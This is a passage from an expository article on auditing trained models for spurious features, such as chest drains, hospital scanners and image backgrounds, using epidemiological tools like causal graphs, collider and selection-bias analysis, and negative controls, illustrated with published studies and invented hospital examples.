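# Detecting spurious features in trained models with tools from confounding analysis

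## Spurious features, confounders and the two questions an audit asks

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in a particular dataset but is not a legitimate basis for the task. In a well-known example, a classifier meant to find collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays can learn to find chest drains instead, because doctors commonly treat the condition with a drain, which is visible on the image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warned that such a classifier might miss emergency patients whose lungs have just collapsed, because they do not have a drain yet. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) still uses the drain example as a test case for changing what a model relies on.

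Epidemiologists have faced a similar problem for longer. An exposure and a disease can be correlated in a population without one causing the other, and they use causal graphs, negative controls and sensitivity analysis to deal with this. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks what a trained model relies on, can borrow most of these tools.

Zech and colleagues mainly studied pneumonia. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks on images from two of them, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A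 rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861.

The network did better than that, with an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from the two hospitals, but it scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The higher pooled score suggests that much of the network's performance came from telling the hospitals apart. On images from the third system, in Indiana, the AUC was 0.815, though this estimate is imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

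In a follow-up experiment, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that 5% of images from both Mount Sinai and NIH showed pneumonia. The network scored 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana, which was not in the training data. They then changed the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH. The network's score rose to 0.899 on the usual test, which uses images from the training hospitals, but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

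### Three words that get mixed up

The drain and the hospital are spurious features of their datasets whether or not any model uses them. A *shortcut* is a decision rule in a trained model that relies on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gave the word this sense, treating shortcuts as one group among the many rules a network could learn.

A *confounder*, by contrast, is a common cause of two variables that makes them associated without either causing the other. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of cigarette lighters. People who carry a lighter have more strokes, although the lighter doesn't cause them. Smoking is the confounder because it leads people to carry lighters and also causes strokes.

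Much machine-learning writing uses "confounder" for the spurious feature itself rather than for the common cause. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "confounders" among the current names for shortcuts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of COVID-19 X-rays, applies the term to cues such as the signature of a particular X-ray machine. Older usage adds to the confusion, because "spurious association" was once a common term for confounding itself, as Greenland and Robins recall in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (2009). The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping "confounder" for the common cause.

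Mistaking a spurious feature for a confounder leads an auditor to adjust for the wrong variable. The standard response to a confounder is to adjust for it by comparing only cases in which it has the same value. An auditor who thinks the X-ray machine is the confounder will therefore compare images from the same machine. This holds fixed the feature whose influence is in question, without adjusting for the real common cause.

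Some spurious features involve no confounder. A doctor inserts a chest drain because the lung has collapsed, so the disease itself causes the feature. Legitimate signs are also effects of disease, as when pneumonia causes a shadow on the lung. Causal structure alone therefore does not determine which features are spurious, because that also depends on how the task is defined. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with photographs of birds. The background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, but if the task is to classify them by where they live, the background is relevant and the anatomy is spurious.

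### Where spurious correlations come from, and why training finds them

The bird photographs come from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, weighted to match the training mix. Its accuracy was 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

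Such a correlation can arise in two ways. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so even a random sample of the world's bird photographs would link bird and background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls this kind of correlation *world-induced*. Suppose instead that one photographer, who signs every picture, supplied all the waterbirds and none of the landbirds. The signature then predicts the label perfectly, but only because of how the data were collected, so the correlation is *sampling-induced*. More representative sampling can remove this kind of correlation, but not the world-induced kind.

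Real datasets tend to have both. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which staff wheel to patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, so its patients were probably sicker. Its labelling software also counted an image as positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, which raised the recorded pneumonia rate further.

An ordinary test set offers little protection against spurious features. It usually comes from the same source as the training data and, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, often contains the same spurious correlations, so average accuracy stays high. Data from another hospital provide a stronger test, but that test can also miss a spurious feature. If every hospital uses portable scanners for its sickest patients, a model that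 relies on the scanner type will stay accurate at other hospitals but still be of little clinical use, a possibility that Zech and colleagues raise.

None of this forces a network to use the background, since the bird is in the picture too. But when both rules fit the training data, the data don't show which one is intended, and training tends to produce the one that is easier to learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each image had two halves, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to give the label. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the vehicle was swapped.

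LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this sort for a small two-layer network. The true label depends on two inputs jointly, and a third input agrees with the label in nearly every example. The network learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and this hinders it from learning the real rule. It ends up right on almost all examples where the third input agrees with the label and wrong on almost all the others, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the real rule without the third input. The proof requires a near-perfect correlation. For weaker correlations, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule but doesn't forget the spurious feature.

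The amount of training data also matters, and more of it can make a model either less or more likely to rely on a spurious feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Describing the labels of N examples with a given rule takes L + N × D bits, where L is the length of the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. Suppose the rule about the bird's anatomy takes 5,000 more bits to write down than the rule about the background, but saves half a bit per image. The anatomy rule then gives the shorter total description only when there are more than 10,000 images. With far more data, the theory predicts that the learner will switch to complex cues about where each image came from, if those cues improve accuracy. The paper's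 networks, trained on coloured and watermarked digits, switched features much as the theory predicted. Collecting more data is therefore a reasonable remedy for a crude shortcut, but it could lead the model to learn a subtler one.

Even the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, affects which features a model learns. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), standard gradient descent performed better than a newer optimizer called Muon when a spurious pixel was faint, but worse when the pixel was bright. So an auditor cannot tell from the data alone which features a given model has learned.

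### The two questions

An audit therefore has two questions to answer, and they need different evidence.

1. Does the feature predict the label in the data for a non-causal reason?
2. Does the trained model's output depend on the feature?

The first question is about the dataset and the world that produced it, and the second is about the model. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the other. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found this with models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this does not show that any model uses the word. To find out, Ravuru and Srivastava rewrote sentences to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the prediction changed. Of ten suspect patterns, the language model BERT depended on nine and its close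 relative RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same data. On a sentiment task, the models depended on none of the patterns that correlated with the label.

Researchers often treat a third finding as an answer to the second question. They show that they can recover the scanner, the hospital or the patient's sex from a model's internal representation, and conclude that the model uses this information. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, state that this does not demonstrate reliance. For example, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that the networks with the two-part images learn something about the vehicle, but their predictions do not depend on it. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present an audit toolkit that defines a shortcut as information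 about an attribute that remains in a model's internal representation once the label is accounted for. A positive result from the toolkit is a good reason to test whether the model's output depends on the attribute, but does not show that it does.

The auditor has a large advantage over the epidemiologist on the second question. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, describe the epidemiologist's difficulty in terms of potential outcomes: every person has one outcome with the exposure and another without it, and nobody ever observes both. Researchers also can't make people take up smoking, so they compare different people and argue about whether the groups were alike to begin with. An auditor can often observe both outcomes by running the model on an image, changing the suspected feature, and running the same model again.

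This doesn't help with the first question, because nobody can repeat the hospital's data collection with the scanners reassigned. It also leaves four difficulties with the second question.

Features tend to occur together, so removing one may leave others that carry the same information. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived with inverted colours and distinctive text. If an auditor removes the text, the colours still identify the department. Edits are also imperfect. Painting out a marker may leave a smudge, and the model may react to that instead. Owners of closed models may not let an outsider submit altered images, or may release only a yes or no when the auditor needs a score.

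The fourth difficulty, probably the worst, is that nobody can edit a feature that nobody has thought of. Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand, after a network had learned to separate the two departments without error. Other cues are even harder to spot, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks exploited signals that are not obvious to humans. Where any of these difficulties arises, the auditor has to work as an epidemiologist does, from records of inputs and outputs.

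### A running example

This example is invented but inspired by the pneumonia study. A hospital has 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 from patients with pneumonia and 1,000 from patients without it. A portable scanner took 800 of the X-rays with pneumonia and 200 of those without. A fixed scanner took the rest. A trained model flags the X-rays it classifies as showing pneumonia.

| Patient | Scanner | Images | Flagged | Share flagged |
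|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Portable | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Pneumonia | Fixed | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| No pneumonia | Portable | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| No pneumonia | Fixed | 800 | 40 | 5% |

The model is right on 1,740 of the 2,000 images, or 87%, but the rule "portable means pneumonia" is already right on 80%. The scanner type alone also has an AUC of 0.80. In a random pair of one sick and one healthy patient, only the sick one had the portable scanner 64% of the time, and both had the same kind 32% of the time. AUC counts these ties as half, which gives 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

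Epidemiologists usually summarize the same link as a *risk ratio*, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. Pneumonia is present in 80% of portable images and 20% of fixed ones, so the risk ratio is 4. The model flags 86% of portable images and 16% of fixed ones, a risk ratio of about 5.4. A perfect model would flag exactly the patients with pneumonia, so its ratio would be 4. This model's flags are therefore more strongly associated with the portable scanner than pneumonia itself is.

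These figures don't establish that the model relies on the scanner, because the hospital did not record how ill each patient was. Very ill patients get the portable scanner, and their pneumonia is easier to see. Severity is therefore a confounder, and the model could flag 95% of pneumonia patients on the portable scanner and 60% on the other without using any information about the scanner. Suppose it did that and flagged 5% of patients without pneumonia on either machine. The risk ratio for its flags would still be 4.8. The actual gap among patients without pneumonia, 50% against 5%, is harder to explain by severity, though patients who are gravely ill with something else may also have lungs that look bad.

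The first question is fairly easy to answer here, since portable scanners do not cause pneumonia. The second is open, and it matters in practice. If the hospital moved everyone to the fixed scanner and the model's rates stayed the same, the model would miss 40% of pneumonia cases.

A sensible audit starts with a graph of what causes what. The auditor then runs quick checks in which no effect should appear, first on the images and then on the labels. If a check does show an effect, the auditor searches for the feature responsible, tests it in the existing records, and then changes it in the images and measures the output. Finally, the auditor calculates how strong an unrecorded cause, such as severity, would have to be to overturn the result. These steps need some changes for language models, and they may not be enough for a model that has learned a wrong goal, not just a wrong cue.

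## Drawing the causal graph

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to take a different value, with everything else held constant, would change how likely B is. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) recommend drawing one for any medical imaging dataset, after finding out how people collected and labelled the images. They point out that a missing arrow is also a strong assumption, because it means one variable has no direct effect on the other.

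The graph for the invented hospital has six variables and seven arrows. Suppose the hospital's labels come from a laboratory test rather than from a doctor reading the X-ray.

| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia → severity | Pneumonia makes people ill |
| Severity → scanner | Staff take the portable scanner to the sickest patients |
| Pneumonia → image | Pneumonia causes a shadow on the lung |
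| Severity → image | The lungs of very ill patients tend to look worse |
| Scanner → image | Each machine has its own contrast, text and markers |
| Pneumonia → recorded label | The laboratory test detects the infection |
| Image → model output | The model receives the image and nothing else |

The last arrow is certain, because an auditor can see what goes into the model. The other six are assumptions about the hospital.

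### Chains, forks and colliders

Pneumonia, severity and the scanner form a *chain*: pneumonia → severity → scanner. Severity is a *mediator*, a variable through which one thing affects another. The scanner therefore predicts pneumonia, but only through severity. Among equally ill patients, the scanner doesn't help predict who has pneumonia, because the staff choose it based only on how ill someone is.

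Severity is also the middle of a *fork*: scanner ← severity → image. It affects both the choice of scanner and how the lungs look, so scanner and image would be associated even if the scanner had no effect on the image. Holding severity fixed removes this association, just as it does in the chain.

A *collider* is a variable that two others both affect. In scanner → image ← pneumonia, the image is a collider, and this path carries no association until someone holds the image fixed. If an X-ray looks hazy, learning that it came from a scanner that often produces hazy images makes pneumonia less likely. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the classic case of two unrelated diseases, each serious enough to put someone in hospital. Among hospital patients the two are negatively correlated, since a patient who doesn't have one of them is more likely to have the other.

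These rules also apply to longer paths, which may follow arrows in either direction. One blocked point blocks the whole path. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) adds a rule for proxies: holding an effect of a variable fixed is like partly holding the variable itself fixed.

The auditor wants to know how the scanner affects the model's output. The causal path is scanner → image → output. A *back-door path* between the two is one that enters the scanner through an arrow pointing into it, and there are two of these:

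- scanner ← severity → image → output
- scanner ← severity ← pneumonia → image → output

The *back-door criterion* identifies the variables that an auditor should hold fixed. A set of variables meets it if none is an effect of the scanner and together they block every back-door path. The set containing only severity meets the criterion.

The running example compared patients with the same recorded label, but this does not block both paths. If the laboratory test is accurate, holding the label fixed also holds pneumonia fixed, which blocks the second path. The first path stays open because it doesn't go through pneumonia, and patients with pneumonia still differ in how ill they are. If the test makes mistakes, holding the label fixed only partly blocks even the second path.

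### Which features are legitimate, and which adjustments do harm

Information about pneumonia reaches the image in three ways: directly as a shadow, through severity as worse-looking lungs, and through severity and then the scanner. The task still determines which of these the model may use, but the graph lets people argue about particular arrows. It helps to ask whether an arrow would be the same at another hospital. Castro and colleagues describe adding a variable for the hospital, with arrows to whatever works differently between hospitals. In the pneumonia graph, it would point to the scanner, since each hospital has its own rules about who gets the portable one.

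According to *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Bellamy and colleagues use a similar idea to define a shortcut predictor as one that is associated with the outcome and specific to a site, such as a hospital's watermark on a heart trace. Being specific to a site is a useful warning sign, but a feature can be the same at every hospital and still be illegitimate.

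The graph also rules out some adjustments that look sensible. The scanner affects the output partly through contrast, so contrast is a mediator. If an auditor matches portable and fixed images on contrast to compare like with like, the match hides part of the reliance that the auditor is looking for.

Another common habit is to adjust for everything that happened before the exposure. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that this too can introduce bias, and *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) gives a structure in which it does. In the hospital example, suppose a patient's address affects which building they go to, and so which scanner they get, while old lung scars affect the image. Suppose address and scars also both affect whether the patient once attended a lung clinic. Attendance is then a collider, so adjusting for it links address with scars, and therefore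 the scanner with the image. The auditor should not adjust for attendance unless they also adjust for address or scars.

Adjusting for a common effect of two variables can introduce a large bias into the estimated effect of one on the other. In a worked example in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), the true effect is 0.20, but this adjustment changes the estimate to −0.19.

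### A collider made by the archive

*The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) describes restricting the data to a subset as another way to produce collider bias, besides adjusting for a variable. Any dataset could therefore have this bias, because every dataset is a subset of some larger set of data.

In a second invented hospital, the choice of scanner has nothing to do with illness. The hospital X-rays 200 patients with pneumonia and 800 without, using the portable scanner for half of each group. The fixed scanner saves every image automatically. Staff have to upload portable images by hand, and do so for 90% of patients with pneumonia but only 10% of the others.

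| Scanner | X-rayed, with pneumonia | X-rayed, without | Saved, with pneumonia | Saved, without | Pneumonia among saved images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 100 | 400 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Fixed | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 20% |

Pneumonia was present in 20% of the images taken on each scanner, but in the archive it is about 3.5 times as common in images from the portable one. The scanner and the disease have no common cause and neither affects the other, but both affect whether an image is saved. A model trained on this archive could learn to use the scanner to predict pneumonia, and an auditor who searched for a confounder would not find one.

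Selection can also hide an association. Suppose the first hospital gives an auditor only the images its model flagged. Pneumonia is present in 760 of the 860 flagged portable images (88%) and 120 of the 160 flagged fixed ones (75%). The risk ratio drops from 4 to about 1.2, and the scanner now seems barely related to the disease. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* describes a worse case, in which studying only people with high blood pressure reduces a real correlation between an exposure and a confounder to zero. Adjusting for the confounder in that sample no longer removes the bias.

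Castro and colleagues give a real example from dermatology. Doctors take a biopsy only when a skin lesion looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy results does not represent skin lesions in general. An auditor should therefore ask early on how each case got into the dataset and add "included in the data" to the graph as a variable.

### Does the image cause the label?

Castro and colleagues call a prediction task *causal* if the input causes the label and *anti-causal* if the label causes the input. To tell them apart, they ask whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would not change, so predicting it from a photograph of the skin is anti-causal. A dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" might well change, because it comes from looking at the lesion, so predicting the verdict is causal.

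Labels taken from radiology reports, like those in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, are harder to classify. The radiologist reads the image, which suggests that the image causes the label. But the report may also draw on blood tests, which editing the image would not affect. In the invented hospital the label comes from a laboratory test, so the task is anti-causal. (Strictly, pneumonia causes both the image and the test result, but the test result stands in for the disease.)

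### What an unaffected model should look like in the data

The direction matters because it determines which pattern in the data an auditor should look for. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a strict definition. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if the feature had taken the value z. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to the feature if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For the pneumonia model, this means the output would never change if the same patient's X-ray were taken with the other scanner.

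Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so nobody can directly check whether a model meets this definition. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived patterns that any counterfactually invariant model must show in such data.

| Direction | Further conditions | Required pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | None | Output is independent of the feature among cases with the same label |
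| Input causes label | Feature and label may have a common cause, but selection did not link them | Output is independent of the feature outright |
| Input causes label | Selection may have linked feature and label, but they have no common cause, and their association is purely spurious | Output is independent of the feature among cases with the same label |

The association between the feature and the label is called "purely spurious" if, once we know the feature and the part of the input it does not affect, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label.

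The example for the second row is a model that predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. Book reviews may be more positive than reviews of other products, and book buyers may also be quicker to click "helpful", so the type of product is a common cause of sentiment and votes. A model that ignores sentiment should give positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores overall, but the distributions could still differ among reviews with the same number of votes.

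Using the wrong row can harm the model. Veitch and colleagues turned the two patterns into training penalties and applied them to BERT on Amazon clothing reviews. In one anti-causal task, where the label causes the text, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial signal. Reversing the signal changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the matching penalty and at best 2.8% with the other, and achieving good invariance with the other penalty greatly reduced accuracy. In another anti-causal task, with real sentiment as the feature, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty at all.

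The pneumonia model belongs in the first row and fails to show that row's pattern, because within each label it flags a larger share of patients on the portable scanner. However, the patterns are necessary only if the causal graph is right. Veitch and colleagues assume that no common cause links the feature to the part of the input that the feature does not affect, and they name this assumption as their main limitation. Severity is such a common cause in the hospital.

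Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that even the best possible predictor can have different error rates in different groups of patients if the disease looks different in each group. The disease does look different in the sicker patients on the portable scanner, so a model that doesn't rely on a spurious feature could still fail the test.

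*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a more general rule. An invariant model's output must be independent of the feature once the auditor holds fixed any valid adjustment set, which is a set of variables that is enough to remove the bias from the comparison. Severity is such a set in the hospital example, so the auditor should test whether the model flags equally ill patients at the same rate on both scanners. The hospital can't run this test because it did not record severity.

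Passing the right test would not prove invariance either, because the tests compare rates between groups, while invariance is defined for individuals. Suppose a model divides patients into two halves at random. It flags those in the first half only if they had the portable scanner, and those in the second half only if they had the fixed one. It then flags 50% of patients on each machine, whatever their illness, and passes every test of this kind, even though switching scanners would change the output for every patient. Veitch and colleagues add that a test can also mislead if some values of the feature never occur in the data, or if the graph omits a common cause of the feature and the input.

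Fawkes and Evans proved that passing any number of independence tests puts no bound on how often a yes-or-no output would change with the feature. They also proved that, in almost all models with discrete variables, an exactly invariant predictor can use only variables that the feature does not affect. A scanner probably affects every pixel, so exact invariance may be too much to ask of a useful X-ray model, and measuring how much the output changes is more sensible. Passing the tests is still some evidence, because in experiments by Veitch and colleagues, when models came closer to the right pattern, their outputs usually changed less after the researchers altered the text.

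### Picking out several features at once

So far the auditor has suspected only one variable, but hospitals record dozens about each patient and image. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, use a graph to narrow these down. They assume that the label and some of the recorded variables cause the image, that these variables are correlated with the label but neither causes the other, and that the image causes none of the recorded variables. They then apply two tests to each variable.

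1. Is it still associated with the label when all the other recorded variables are held fixed? If not, they drop it.
2. Is it still associated with the image when the label and all the other recorded variables are held fixed? If so, they keep it.

The second test is difficult because an image has so many pixels. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network to predict the recorded variables from the image and test its predictions instead of the image.

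One experiment used a version of Waterbirds with two planted spurious features, the background and some small black patches, plus ten decoy variables that affected the label but not the image. The method identified exactly the two planted features in all 10 runs. Testing the raw images instead found both in 1 run and only one of them in the other 9.

Zheng and Makar also used the selected variables to train a more robust model, by reweighting the data and penalizing dependence on those variables. On eye scans for diabetic retinopathy with planted artifacts, they reversed the correlation between artifact and disease at test time. Their model had an AUC of 0.72 (standard error 0.026), against 0.69 for ordinary training, so the gain is not convincing. The experiment had only one recorded variable, so it tested removing a spurious feature but not selecting several.

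The assumptions matter in the pneumonia example. If the hospital started to record severity, the first test would drop the scanner, because the scanner doesn't help predict pneumonia among equally ill patients. That might be fine for retraining, since breaking the link between severity and the label would also break the link between the scanner and the label. But an auditor who read the result as a list of features the model might be using would wrongly rule out the scanner.

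### Objections to relying on a graph

Causal graphs rest on the analyst's assumptions, as critics point out, but so do analyses without graphs. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) notes that most research on causal fairness either assumes the graph is known or infers it from data using strong, untestable assumptions. Without a graph, anyone who compares patients with the same label is still assuming something about severity. Drawing the graph makes it easier for a doctor at the hospital to object to that assumption. Parts of a graph can also be tested. As *No Fair Lunch* (2023) explains, each graph implies that certain variables are independent when others are held fixed. The pneumonia graph would be wrong if the scanner still predicted pneumonia among equally ill patients.

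Several graphs may pass such checks yet call for opposite adjustments. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) show this in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, using digits whose colour is correlated with the label. They draw the correlation once as a fork, with a hidden common cause, and once as a collider held fixed. Adjusting for colour removes bias in their collider graph but adds it in their fork graph. They prefer the collider graph, but the correlation alone would fit either. When this happens, the auditor can ask the people who collected the data, or do the analysis under each plausible graph and report whether the conclusion changes. Experiments on the model can also help, but they can't show how the data came about, such as how a hospital chose its scanners.

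Pixels and words are also hard to treat as variables in a causal graph. No one can draw an arrow for every pixel, and "the look of the lungs" is hard to define. Veitch and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary. They divide the input into three parts: what the feature does not affect, what has no causal link to the label, and what is linked to both. The auditor needs a well-defined feature, such as scanner type, recorded for each case, but doesn't need to know which pixels belong to which part. This works less well for a feature like writing style, which is hard to record.

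Some unreliable predictors involve no confounder. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) lists selection and reverse causation as other sources of spurious associations, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds separate text-classification tests for confounding, selection and features that the label itself generates. The scanner's link with pneumonia and the chest drain's link with a collapsed lung are both of this last kind. These cases are a good reason not to search only for confounders, but a causal graph can still represent them because it can show chains as well as forks.

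The graph suggests testing whether a model relies on the drain by holding the label fixed and comparing how often the model flags collapsed lungs with and without a drain. If a collapsed lung were the only reason for a drain, a sound model would flag both groups equally often. But doctors are probably more likely to insert a drain when the collapse is large, and a large collapse is also easier to see, so the auditor would also need to know the size of the collapse.

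## Negative controls on the input

The auditor of the pneumonia model cannot compare equally ill patients, because the hospital did not record severity. Epidemiologists often lack a variable they need too, and they can respond by repeating the analysis in a setting where the true effect should be zero. If an association appears anyway, it probably comes from bias.

*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) applied this idea to the flu vaccine. Many earlier studies had found that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated ones. The new study followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and also compared the two groups outside the flu season, when the vaccine has little to protect against.

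| Period | Risk ratio for death, vaccinated against unvaccinated | Risk ratio for pneumonia hospitalization |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During flu season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After flu season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death before the flu season started. The vaccine can't explain that, so healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated. This bias was large enough to account for the whole association during the flu season. The vaccine may still have saved lives, but the comparison could not show whether it did. Adjusting for diagnoses in the patients' medical records failed to remove the bias and moved all the estimates further from 1. Without the pre-season figures, this shift could have been mistaken for a stronger vaccine effect.

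Death before the flu season is a *negative-control outcome*, an outcome that the exposure cannot affect but that shares the real outcome's sources of bias. A *negative-control exposure* is a variable that cannot cause the outcome but shares the real exposure's sources of bias. In a study of the flu vaccine, this might be a routine eye test, which doesn't prevent pneumonia but is probably more common among people who look after their health. If people who had eye tests were also hospitalized with pneumonia less often, their general health would be the likely reason.

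Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit Lipsitch and colleagues with popularizing the term in epidemiology. The idea came from laboratory experiments, where researchers leave out the key ingredient and check that nothing happens. A valid control has to meet two conditions:

1. **No causal link.** The control outcome is not causally related to the exposure, or the control exposure is not causally related to the outcome.
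2. **Shared bias structure.** The control is subject to the same confounders, or other sources of bias, as the variable it replaces.

A real effect will look like bias if the first condition fails. If the second fails, the control can show no effect even when the main result is badly biased. A person's lottery numbers have no effect on pneumonia, for example, but they would be useless as a control because they are unrelated to health. Real controls rarely share every confounder, so Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which confounders matter and what will count as a null result.

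### Two experiments with stripped input

In machine learning, the counterpart of a negative-control exposure is the part of the input that should not reveal the answer. An auditor can give the model an X-ray with the lungs covered, or a question about an image without the image. For the X-ray test to be valid, the disease must have no visible effects in the part that remains, and that part must still contain whatever might reveal the answer, such as text or the image border.

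The auditor can use the stripped inputs to test the dataset or the existing model, and people often confuse the two tests. To test the dataset, the auditor trains a new model on the stripped inputs. If that model predicts the label better than chance on fresh examples, the part of the input that remains contains information about the label. Running the existing model on the stripped inputs tests whether it can use that information.

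Suppose the auditor covers the lungs in the invented hospital's 2,000 X-rays but leaves the scanner's text visible. A new network could learn to label every portable image as pneumonia, and would be right about 80% of the time. It could do this even if the hospital's own model did not rely on the scanner at all.

The auditor then runs the hospital's model on the covered images. Suppose it flags 70% of portable images and 10% of fixed ones, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. It would be right on 1,360 of the 2,000 images, or 68%, with the lungs covered. The model can evidently get information from the rest of the image, although it might rely on this less when the lungs are visible.

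Suppose instead that the model flags none of the covered images. Its accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing, but it could still rely heavily on the scanner. The training data contained no X-rays with a black rectangle, and the model may give low scores to any image so unlike the ones it was trained on.

### What new models learn from the leftovers

Language researchers used the first experiment before it became common in medical imaging. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and judges whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues used models that were given only the hypothesis to expose artifacts left by the people who wrote the examples (described in *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Such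 a model can use patterns like the link between the word "never" and contradiction, which Ravuru and Srivastava measured.

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, ran the same kind of test on breast scans. Many scans have a *view marker*, a label showing which breast was imaged and from what angle. They removed everything except the markers from the scans and trained a network to predict cancer. The network had an AUC of 0.691 on American exams (95% confidence interval 0.644 to 0.736) and 0.542 on British ones (0.514 to 0.572).

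Tsue and colleagues attribute the American result to missing markers. In that dataset, 2.6% of training images without markers showed cancer, against 1.2% of images with them. The markers may also have carried other information, because the test set's image counts imply that knowing only whether a marker is present would give an AUC of about 0.59, below the network's 0.691. The network's score is for whole exams, though, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The researchers removed all markings outside the breast before training their main cancer models, so the 0.691 applies to the American dataset and not to those models.

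Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran both experiments on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public dataset. They made five versions of each image:

- the full image
- the image with the lungs covered along their outline
- the image with a rectangular box covering the lungs
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the box containing the lungs

They trained a separate set of networks on each version and tested every network on all five. Networks tested on the version used to train them had AUCs from 0.85 to 0.93 for effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Networks trained and tested with a box over the lungs still had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts do not seem to explain all of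 the networks' performance.

The networks could also have scored well because the disease was still visible. Covering only the lungs leaves the heart in view, so an enlarged heart could still be seen, as could fluid beside the lungs. Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read some of the images. With the lungs hidden, the resident found two of 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart. Only one person read the images and the sample was small, but the result suggests that the networks were mostly using features that a doctor would not.

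### Running the existing model

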